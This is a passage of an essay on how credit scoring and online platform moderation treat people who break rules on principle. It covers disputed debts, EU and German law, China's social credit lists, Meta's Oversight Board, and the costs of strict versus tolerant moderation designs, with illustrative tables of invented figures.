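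Lenders have strong grounds for rejecting unsupported explanations, but the reason for a missed payment may still help predict whether someone will repay other debts. Someone who withholds one payment over faulty goods and pays everything else on time may be a good risk for a car loan. In 2014, CFPB researchers found that people with medical debts in collection tended to repay other debts better than their scores suggested. Newer scoring models give medical debts less weight or ignore them, so this scoring rule was successfully challenged on predictive accuracy, the standard lenders themselves use.

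An invented example shows what a bureau would need to do the same for disputed debts. Suppose 1,000 borrowers are 90 days late, and 50 of them have paid the disputed money into a court account, as some states allow tenants to do. Of those 50, five later default on another loan, compared with 380 of the other 950.

| How the bureau groups the borrowers | Borrowers | Later defaults | Default rate |
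|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1,000 | 385 | 38.5% |
| Money paid into court | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 380 | 40% |
| Anyone who claims a dispute, if 200 others copy the claim | 250 | 85 | 34% |

A model that leaves out the reason assigns all 1,000 people a 38.5% risk, which is nearly right for most of them and badly wrong for the 50. Separating the 50 would make the forecast more accurate. But if the bureau accepted the claim without evidence and 200 of the others made it too, lenders would learn almost nothing from the label. The deposit is useful evidence because only someone with the money to pay can make it.

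The real numbers may differ. Principled refusers might default more often, particularly if they object to debt in general. Bureaus and lenders could find out by following borrowers whose disputes a court or arbitrator has settled. Until they do, the claim that motive is irrelevant to repayment is untested, though it is a reasonable starting assumption for a lender with no evidence about the borrower's motive.

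### The right to a human decision in the European Union

European law gives borrowers more ways to question an automated refusal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorizes. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

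Credit bureaus used to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply to them because they only calculated a score and the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. A German applicant who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the bureau, which can, would have no duty to.

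The judgment doesn't ban credit scores. A bureau can rely on one of the exceptions, and a lender that gives real weight to other evidence may not be drawing strongly on the score. Bureaus and lenders can still argue about how much reliance counts as drawing strongly.

The Court said more about explanations in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court said the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not, since few people could understand it. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the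 two sides' interests.

For the sofa borrower, such an explanation might be "Without the missed payment, you would have qualified." This identifies the entry to dispute but gives no one a reason to overlook it, and a human reviewer who hears the whole story may still refuse the loan.

Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act does more for people who withhold payment, because it restricts which unpaid debts may count towards a score. A debt can count after two written reminders and a warning, but only if the debtor hasn't disputed it. It can also count, for example, if there is a final court judgment, if the debtor has acknowledged it, or if the arrears are serious enough for the lender to end the contract without notice. A borrower who writes back to say that the sofa was broken can therefore block the most ordinary way for a debt to count, and the shop may have to prove its claim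 in court first. In the SCHUFA case, the Court seriously doubted whether Section 31 is compatible with the GDPR, but left the German court to decide. It would be a pity to lose the rule on disputed debts along with the rest, because it puts the burden of going to court on the party that wants the sanction.

Article 22 of the GDPR is framed as a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it to set out when such decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to justify automation, although borrowers would keep the right to human intervention. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

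A new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since November 20, 2026. When a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review by a person. These rights apply even if the software didn't decide alone, so lenders can't avoid them by having an employee approve each result.

### China's separate lists and scores

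China has no single national social credit score that rises and falls with everything a citizen does, though many Western accounts describe one. The term "social credit" covers several systems with different operators and penalties, and much of the work concerns whether companies obey regulations.

| System | Who runs it | What it covers | Typical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial credit records | The central bank | Loans and repayments | A bank refuses a loan or charges more |
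| Sesame Credit | Ant Group, a private company | Users of its payment app who opt in | Rentals without a deposit and other perks |
| List of judgment defaulters | The courts | People and companies that don't obey a court judgment | Public naming, no flights or high-speed trains |
| Local pilots | Some cities and counties | Residents, often volunteers | Mostly small rewards |

The myth that China gives every citizen a national score has understandable origins. A government plan published in 2014 used "credit" to mean both financial reliability and general honesty, and reporters often combined Sesame Credit's three-digit score with the courts' travel bans. Some local governments also tried to score their residents. In 2010, Suining County in Jiangsu province gave residents points and deducted them for certain kinds of petitioning, a traditional way of complaining to higher officials. Chinese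 state media compared the scheme to the "good citizen" certificates issued under Japanese occupation. The pilot penalized dissent directly, but it was never a national system.

The courts' list has done more documented harm to critics. It dates from 2013 and is meant for people who can obey a judgment but won't, or who hide assets or otherwise evade enforcement. Judgments can order apologies as well as payments. Liu Hu, an investigative journalist who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case over his reporting. A court later listed him for failing to comply with the judgment, and in 2017 he found he could not buy a plane ticket. Human Rights Watch described the case of Li Xiaolin, a lawyer whom a court listed because it considered a court-ordered apology insincere.

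Most people on the list owe money, and the courts added about 2.5 million entries in 2024 alone, so these cases don't show that it was built to find critics. The danger for a critic begins with the defamation judgment, and the list then greatly increases the penalty for ignoring it. Unlike an American credit score, the list depends partly on why someone hasn't complied, since people who can't pay are not supposed to be on it. That makes matters worse for someone who refuses on principle, because open refusal is what the court is looking for.

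People can leave the list by obeying the judgment, after which the court should remove them within three working days. They can also come off if the other party asks and the court agrees, or if the court ends enforcement in certain circumstances. Anyone who thinks their listing is a mistake can apply to the court, which has 15 days to examine the request. If the court rejects it, they can ask a higher court to reconsider. The restrictions continue in the meantime. Listings for evasion normally end after two years, but a listing for plain refusal has no fixed term.

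National policy has moved towards limiting penalties and making them easier to remove. In December 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies in guidance that they need a basis in law or national policy to classify conduct as untrustworthy and punish it. Party and government leaders issued 23 further measures for the social credit system in March 2025. That June, a State Council plan divided government records of misconduct into minor, ordinary and serious. Agencies generally need not publish minor records. They publish ordinary ones for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years. The national planning agency's revised rules on "credit repair", the procedure for clearing a record, took effect in April 2026.

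The central bank separately offered a one-time amnesty for small loan arrears. It would stop displaying overdue amounts of up to 10,000 yuan incurred from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid them in full by the end of March 2026.

All these forms of repair depend mainly on correcting the original breach. That works for a borrower who fell behind and has since caught up, but it doesn't help a borrower who still believes the debt is unjust or a journalist who still believes the article was true. The journalist can publish the apology and travel again. To contest the apology, they would have to get the defamation judgment overturned in courts that answer to the Communist Party.

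## Choosing sanctions, exceptions and ways to change a rule

A platform can choose penalties, exceptions and ways of revising its rules that give more room to people who still think a rule is wrong.

Suppose a platform removes posts that contradict the national health agency's advice. The agency recommends a daily blood-thinning pill to everyone over 50 to prevent heart attacks. A doctor who has read the trials believes that for healthy people in their fifties, the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit, and posts that they should not start taking the pill. The post breaks the rule, so the platform would be correct to remove it under that rule. The designer has to build the system before anyone knows whether the doctor or the agency is right.

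### Warnings before penalties

A platform can warn people before they post. For instance, software can score a draft and ask the writer to reconsider. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, describe a large randomized trial on Twitter in which such prompts led people to send fewer offensive replies, both at the time and later. They also cite an experiment on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, in which a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments that other users reported.

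A warning can also replace the first penalty. *Content Moderation Futures* suggests letting users undo a breach before any penalty applies, and one of its interviewees said that most people who break a rule are not repeat offenders. Since early 2025, Meta has let people who commit a first, less serious violation avoid a strike (a mark that counts toward later penalties) by completing a short lesson on the rule. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, more than 7.8 million Facebook and Instagram users opened the notice in three months. Nearly 3 million started the lesson and over 80% of those finished it, so roughly three in ten people who opened the notice avoided a strike. These figures don't show whether people broke fewer rules afterwards.

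The wording of a notice may matter too. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a research review, describes evidence that longer explanations work better, and equally well from a moderator or a bot. On Reddit, Zhou and colleagues found that users broke the rules again less often when a notice about a routine removal gave a fuller explanation, but that such explanations could backfire after serious violations. Only 33 of the 480 interactions they tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so designers should treat these results as ideas to try.

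Warnings impose little burden, though they let people break the rule once without penalty on each new account. They work by making people think again, but the doctor has already done that, and people with milder doubts may withdraw a post that the rule allows. The platform could add a button reading "I have read the rule and disagree with it" that sends the writer's reason to the people who wrote the rule. A lesson should test whether people know what the rule says, not whether they agree with it, so that the doctor can pass honestly.

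### Steps between a warning and a ban

Graduated sanctions start light and get heavier with each breach. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) cites Kiesler and colleagues, who recommended them for online communities to make penalties more legitimate and effective. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes how YouTube and Facebook use them. YouTube gives a warning first, then temporarily stops the user from posting after each strike, and removes the channel after three strikes in 90 days. Facebook also starts with a warning, then blocks particular features, and eventually stops people from posting for increasingly long periods.

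*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) tested the milder sanctions on Facebook by comparing people whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold with people whose comments scored just below it. First-time offenders lost the comment and got a warning. Over the next week, they wrote 4.6 fewer comments on average, and Facebook acted against them 0.12 fewer times. Most of the missing comments would therefore probably not have broken a rule in a way the software would have caught, and some of the apparent improvement may be self-censorship.

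Repeat offenders also couldn't post for 24 hours. Over four weeks, deletion prevented 0.28 later interventions per repeat offender, compared with 0.19 per first-time offender. But the true figure for repeat offenders could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.48, so the study doesn't show that the suspension added anything. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no significant effect on its author.

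Longer penalties may not work better than short ones. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019), a study of temporary blocks on Wikipedia, found that the length of a block didn't affect whether editors reoffended. Editors reoffended much less often if a moderator later shortened their block, perhaps because they then saw the system as fair. Moderators may also have shortened blocks for editors who already seemed sorry, so the study is weak evidence for leniency, though it is better evidence against starting with a long suspension.

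Some systems have too few penalties between a minor restriction and a permanent ban. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account that Meta had restricted ten times, each time removing only its ability to broadcast live, a feature open only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Instagram has no temporary suspensions, so the next step was a permanent ban. The Board agreed with the ban because the account had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, but suggested adding intermediate penalties, such as a read-only period in which the user can't post. People who are willing to accept a penalty for protesting also need to know what it is, but the Board found that one Meta page gave five strikes as the threshold for a 30-day restriction while another gave ten.

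These systems also count each repeated post as a new breach, so if the doctor posts the same objection five times, the penalties rise as they would for five separate frauds. One interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* wanted platforms to crack down harder on repeat offenders, who may otherwise keep their influence. That makes sense for fraud, but when breaking a rule does little harm, the platform could count repeated breaches for the same stated reason as one until somebody answers the objection, and never close an account for them.

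### Delaying and forgetting penalties

A platform can act on a post at once but hold back the strike, instead of delaying the whole penalty until an appeal ends. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* records that in September 2025 the company agreed not to give strikes for certain posts showing child abuse if the user clearly meant to condemn it or raise awareness, though it still removes the posts. The Board also proposed letting Meta suspend strikes during crises when the user's intent is unclear, and Meta said it would assess the idea.

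The platform could label the doctor's post, stop recommending it, and add a strike only if an appeal fails. Some people would appeal just to delay the strike, but the platform could limit this by holding back only one strike per user at a time.

Strikes on Meta's platforms expire after a year. The company also gives no strike for most violations in posts more than 90 days old, or for more severe ones in posts more than four years old. The expiry period makes a large difference to someone who protests occasionally. If the doctor broke the rule in January, May and September, he or she would have three current strikes on Meta in September, but never more than one on YouTube, where strikes expire after 90 days. A short period also helps a patient abuser, who can wait for each strike to expire before offending again. The period should therefore be shorter for rules where a repeat violation does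 little harm.

Even after a strike expires, the software may keep enforcing the original decision. Meta keeps banks of digital fingerprints of banned images, and its systems remove every copy. In 2022, the Board dealt with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had added to a bank by mistake. Meta has since built a tool that looks for spikes in the removal of innocent content. If the doctor's chart of bleeding risks entered such a bank, colleagues who shared it would lose their posts too, so the fingerprint also needs an expiry date. The platform should keep the doctor's objection on file after deleting the strike, because whoever reviews the rule will need it.

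### Exceptions and the people who get them

Platforms sometimes leave a post that breaks their rules online because the public has an interest in seeing it. The Board used Meta's newsworthiness exception to restore a post showing the assassination of a Mexican mayoral candidate. It refused to apply the exception to the bullseye posts, which revealed nothing of public interest.

Other exceptions, such as satire, depend on what the author meant. In late 2023, Meta began letting people explain the context of a post when they appeal. According to Oversight Board figures, the company received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hate speech rule in February 2024, and 80% of the people appealing chose to add context. The figures don't show how many of their explanations were true or changed the result.

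An exception that users don't know about mostly helps people who can reach the right employee. Meta allows pictures of bare-chested indigenous women in some circumstances, but had not published this exception when the Oversight Board asked it to in 2025. The Board has also asked Meta to list each rule's exceptions in the rule itself, and Meta was still assessing whether it could.

An exception for conscience would cover people who say they have a duty to break the rule. The doctor could argue that staying silent would betray patients. But a company selling herbal pills could say the same. The platform can't tell who is sincere, but it could set conditions that it can check: the post must state the agency's advice accurately, cite a real trial that supports the objection, sell nothing, and not tell people to stop a treatment they already take. In the system proposed by Slavkovik and colleagues,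 an argument must at least be relevant, fit the record, and not contradict reliable evidence.

Some bad actors would still qualify for the exception, so it should give them little. The platform could leave a qualifying post up with a label linking to the official advice, and not recommend it to anyone. A seller gains much less from that than from an unrestricted post, while the doctor's argument stays public. The exception should not require a medical license, because a license doesn't guarantee honesty and patients who have suffered bleeding may have read the same trials.

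Meta's cross-check program shows a risk of basing protection on who someone is. The program gave posts by high-profile users extra reviews before removal, to prevent embarrassing mistakes. After a whistleblower revealed it, Meta's Oversight Board investigated and found that posts Meta had identified as violations stayed up for days awaiting another review, during the period when posts spread fastest. Backlogs could extend the wait to weeks or months. Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some users escape enforcement.

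The Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check. Meta changed how it chose and monitored the people on the list. It also reported that for 90% of the tasks created in the first half of 2023, the time to resolve a case was 96% shorter than in the previous six months.

The extra review was useful, but Meta gave it to the wrong people. A platform could give it to any post that looks like reasoned criticism, whoever wrote it. Status may still matter where it makes someone a target. The Board recommended that Meta give extra review to journalists in countries that repress the media, with lower follower thresholds in smaller markets, and Meta agreed in part in January 2026.

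### Cases that need a person

The previous steps leave human reviewers with the cases that software can't classify confidently and those where a mistake would make someone lose an account. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* recommends human review before any permanent ban of an established account run by a person, followed by an appeal with a deadline.

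The Oversight Board adds that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same information through the same automated process. The Board received more than 750 comments about account bans, many from people who said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments don't show how common the problem is. In January 2026, Meta was still assessing whether it could stop reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions.

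Targeted review can involve fairly few posts. After the Board objected to the removal of posts about breast cancer symptoms, Meta built a classifier to recognize them. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent human reviewers an extra 1,000 posts that Meta would otherwise have removed.

Moderators only have to decide whether the doctor's post is a reasoned objection and pass the medical question to the people responsible for the rule, since most moderators could not judge whether the doctor has read the trials correctly. Reviewers need written criteria for deciding what counts as a reasoned objection. The Board warns that too much discretion leads to different results in similar cases, while too many instructions make reviewers miss important context. Slowness has some value in restraining enforcement, as Hartzog and colleagues argue, but it doesn't give anyone the expertise to answer the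 doctor.

### Keeping a penalty on one service

Companies sometimes extend a penalty from one account or service to another. When Meta banned the Instagram account that threatened the journalist, it also disabled other accounts linked to the same user. The user kept posting on other companies' platforms, but to a much smaller audience. The Board wants platforms to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, as they already do for terrorism and child safety.

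Sharing protects the target of a threat, who would otherwise have to report the same person to each company. But if several platforms copied one company's finding of "health misinformation", the doctor could not make the argument on any of them, and one company's mistake would spread to the rest.

A platform should therefore share penalties only for grave harms, and send the evidence along with its conclusion so that each recipient can apply its own rules. It should also send recipients the penalty's expiry date and any corrections. Within one company, a strike for a health post should not stop the doctor from using a private messaging service or selling a used car. These limits will give some fraudsters and harassers a second chance elsewhere before anyone catches them.

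### Letting readers choose a filter

A platform can leave a post online and let each reader decide whether to see posts of that kind. Dissenters can then still speak, but the default setting may almost entirely determine whether readers see what they say. When Nextdoor hid comments that users had reported and its software had also scored as likely violations, readers could click to see them. Grüning and Katsaros report that readers did so in under 1% of the cases in which Nextdoor showed the option.

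The two randomized trials on Nextdoor had 100,000 users each. In the second, the platform hid nearly all offensive posts from half the users, which cut their views of such posts by 95%. Filtering didn't measurably reduce how much those users visited or posted, but they also wrote about as many offensive posts as the others. The trials concerned rude or disrespectful content, so readers might react differently if the platform hid a medical argument.

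Hardly anyone would read the doctor's post if the platform hid it by default. If the platform instead labeled the post and let people hide such posts, most would probably leave the setting alone and see it. Filters also suit insults better than health claims, because someone who hides insults avoids most of the harm, while people who choose to read dangerous medical claims may hurt themselves or their children.

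### Asking an outside board to change the rule

All these choices affect what happens to the doctor under the existing rule. To change the rule, the doctor needs access to someone with power over it. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to provide that access, and no other social media company has set up a similar body. The board's decisions on individual posts are binding. Meta must respond to its wider recommendations within 60 days but may reject them.

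The reported success rate depends on what counts as success.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, five-year report | 75% of more than 300 | Recommendations it describes as implemented |
| Oversight Board, 2024 report | 74% of 317 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
| Meta, March 2026 | 80% of 326 | Recommendations it has committed to implement or explore |

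The definition in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* suggests the later 75% may also include unfinished work. In its own figure, Meta counts exploring a recommendation the same as promising to carry it out. An older Oversight Board assessment also has a category for recommendations that Meta said it had implemented, or was already following, without publishing evidence.

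Recommendations about the rules themselves are the most relevant to dissenters. The appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 lists 43 of these: six complete, 34 in progress and three long-term. Eight of 16 recommendations on transparency were complete, as were seven of 30 on enforcement. The appendix covers only one reporting period, so these are not overall completion rates, and Meta also uses "complete" for recommendations it agreed to carry out only in part. Still, the figures suggest that changing a rule takes longer than publishing more information about it.

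Some rules did change. Meta used to remove posts in which the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", appeared near the name of someone on its list of dangerous people. After it adopted most of the Board's advice, the number of daily posts that contained the word and got over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. When Meta allowed an Iranian protest slogan that it had treated as a threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same set of accounts. News events could explain part of either increase.

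The Board has also considered a rule much like the one in the doctor's case. Meta had been removing false claims about masks, social distancing and vaccines, and asked the Board whether labels would be enough (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*). Nine months later, in *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), the Oversight Board advised Meta to keep removing the claims while the World Health Organization considered the pandemic an international emergency. But the Board wanted Meta to review the 80 claims then subject to removal, Tech Policy Press reported.

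The emergency ended two weeks after the Board published its opinion. In June 2023, Meta limited the removals to countries that still had their own emergency declarations. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* says that the company's criteria for worldwide removal no longer applied. Meta declined a recommendation to set up a new process. The rule changed 11 months after Meta asked for advice, and the end of the emergency seems to have mattered at least as much as anyone's objections. A designer can apply this lesson by making a health rule lapse on a fixed date unless its authors renew it with reasons.

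A company can also change its rules much faster without outside advice. In January 2025, Meta cut back its fact-checking and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) quotes the Oversight Board's complaint that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". The Board's influence depends on Meta's cooperation, and Dawn reports that the Board has admitted to frustrations.

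Outside review of this kind is expensive. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) says Meta committed at least $30 million a year in 2024. At about 65 recommendations a year, that is more than $450,000 per recommendation, although the money also pays for case decisions. A small platform could not afford this, but once a year it could ask two or three outside experts to answer the most common objection to each rule.

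### Consultations and community votes

Public consultation lets people object to a rule without being punished first. The platform publishes a draft rule, collects comments, and explains in writing which arguments it accepted. Comments can reveal problems that appeals miss. For example, users can't appeal account bans to the Oversight Board, so before its first case on a ban, the Board had received users' complaints about bans mainly through social media and other informal routes.

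Organized groups can flood a consultation with identical comments, so the platform should answer each distinct argument once, however many people sent it. For the health rule, it would need to hear from doctors who support the agency's advice as well as those who oppose it. The company still makes the decision, and it can ignore the comments or skip the consultation.

Communities can also make their own rules. *Code as Contestable Law* (Hello, Governor!, 2021) describes Kybern.org, a website that helps groups govern themselves. Most software hides actions a user isn't allowed to take, but Kybern shows every possible action and lets any member propose one for the group to discuss or vote on. A member of a medical group using this system could propose restoring the doctor's post and attach the reason.

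The newsletter goes further and suggests letting people take a forbidden action and face the consequences, as they can with most laws. It also proposes making rule changes slow or reversible, so that a group can notice problems and undo the change. Kybern had not built these features, and the newsletter gives no evidence on how well communities made decisions with the system. Votes are a poor way to settle medical facts. A group of people selling herbal remedies might vote to keep dangerous advice and remove the doctor's post.

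### After the rule changes

Even a successful challenge may not help people the platform has already punished. The Advocate reported that in September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, wrote a letter about creators whom YouTube had banned for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules that were by then "no longer in effect". The following month, YouTube announced a trial program that lets some banned creators ask for a new channel.

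Banned creators have to wait a year before they can apply to start again, and YouTube doesn't accept everyone. Those it approves start without their old videos, subscribers or right to earn money, according to ETCentric's *YouTube Offers Some Terminated Accounts a Second Chance*. One banned commentator told the Washington Examiner that YouTube had turned her down without saying why (*Conservative content creators doubt YouTube's free speech turnaround*). YouTube also says that when it hears an appeal, it considers whether the rule has since been retired, but it upholds most appealed bans.

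| Route | What the doctor could get | What the doctor might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | The post back, and advice to change the rule | A hearing, since the Board chooses few cases |
| Public consultation | A written answer to the objection | The post, and any power over the decision |
| Community vote | The post back, or a new rule | Protection from a hostile majority |
| YouTube's return program | A new channel | The old videos and audience |

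A platform that drops a rule should search for every penalty based on it, cancel the strikes, and offer to restore posts and accounts that broke no other rule. This is easy if each penalty carries a code for the clause and the version that applied. The platform would only be ending punishment for something it now allows, without compensating anyone for the time they were banned. That is a reply to the likely objection that restoring accounts rewards people who broke the rule over those who obeyed it.

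### What a tolerant design costs

Human review at this scale costs money, and leaving posts up can cause harm. To see how much a platform might gain and lose, suppose its detector flags 100,000 posts under the health rule in a month. Of these, 70,000 are dangerous falsehoods, 10,000 are reasoned objections like the doctor's, and 20,000 break no rule, often because they quote a false claim to rebut it.

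The strict design removes everything the detector flags and has people review only appeals. The tolerant design automatically removes the 50,000 posts with the highest scores, which include 49,000 falsehoods, 300 reasoned objections and 700 innocent posts. It labels the other 50,000 and has a person read each one. Reasoned objections stay up with their labels. In both designs, a tenth of the people whose posts stay down file an appeal, each review takes three minutes, and reviewers apply the design's own rule correctly nine times out of ten.

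The people who wrote the strict rule review it once a year. In the tolerant design, they also read the logged objections every three months. If the rule is wrong, each review has a one-in-five chance of correcting it.

| Invented monthly results | Strict | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent posts that stay down | 18,200 | 2,400 |
| Reasoned objections that stay down | 9,900 | 1,200 |
| Dangerous falsehoods online after review | 700 | 2,800 |
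| Dangerous falsehoods online while awaiting a first review | 0 | 21,000 |
| Hours of review | 500 | 2,900 |
| Chance of correcting a wrong rule within a year | 20% | 59% |

The tolerant design keeps about 24,500 more innocent posts and reasoned objections online. At $30 an hour, the extra reviews would cost about $71,000 a month, or just under $3 for each of those posts. A large platform could afford that. The 21,000 falsehoods awaiting review are a more serious problem, since many people might read them even with a label. The platform could reduce the harm by reviewing the fastest-spreading posts first.

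The comparison also depends on whether the doctor is right. If the agency's advice is sound, the reasoned objections are misleading too, and the tolerant design leaves about 11,600 bad posts online after review, against 800 under the strict design. If the advice is wrong, the strict design suppresses thousands of useful warnings and has a one-in-five chance of correcting the rule within a year.

The platform can decide this separately for each medical claim. The tolerant design suits claims about the blood-thinning pill, because specialists could reasonably disagree about them and readers have time to ask their own doctor. The strict design is better for posts telling people with type 1 diabetes to stop taking insulin, because anyone who followed that advice could die within days.
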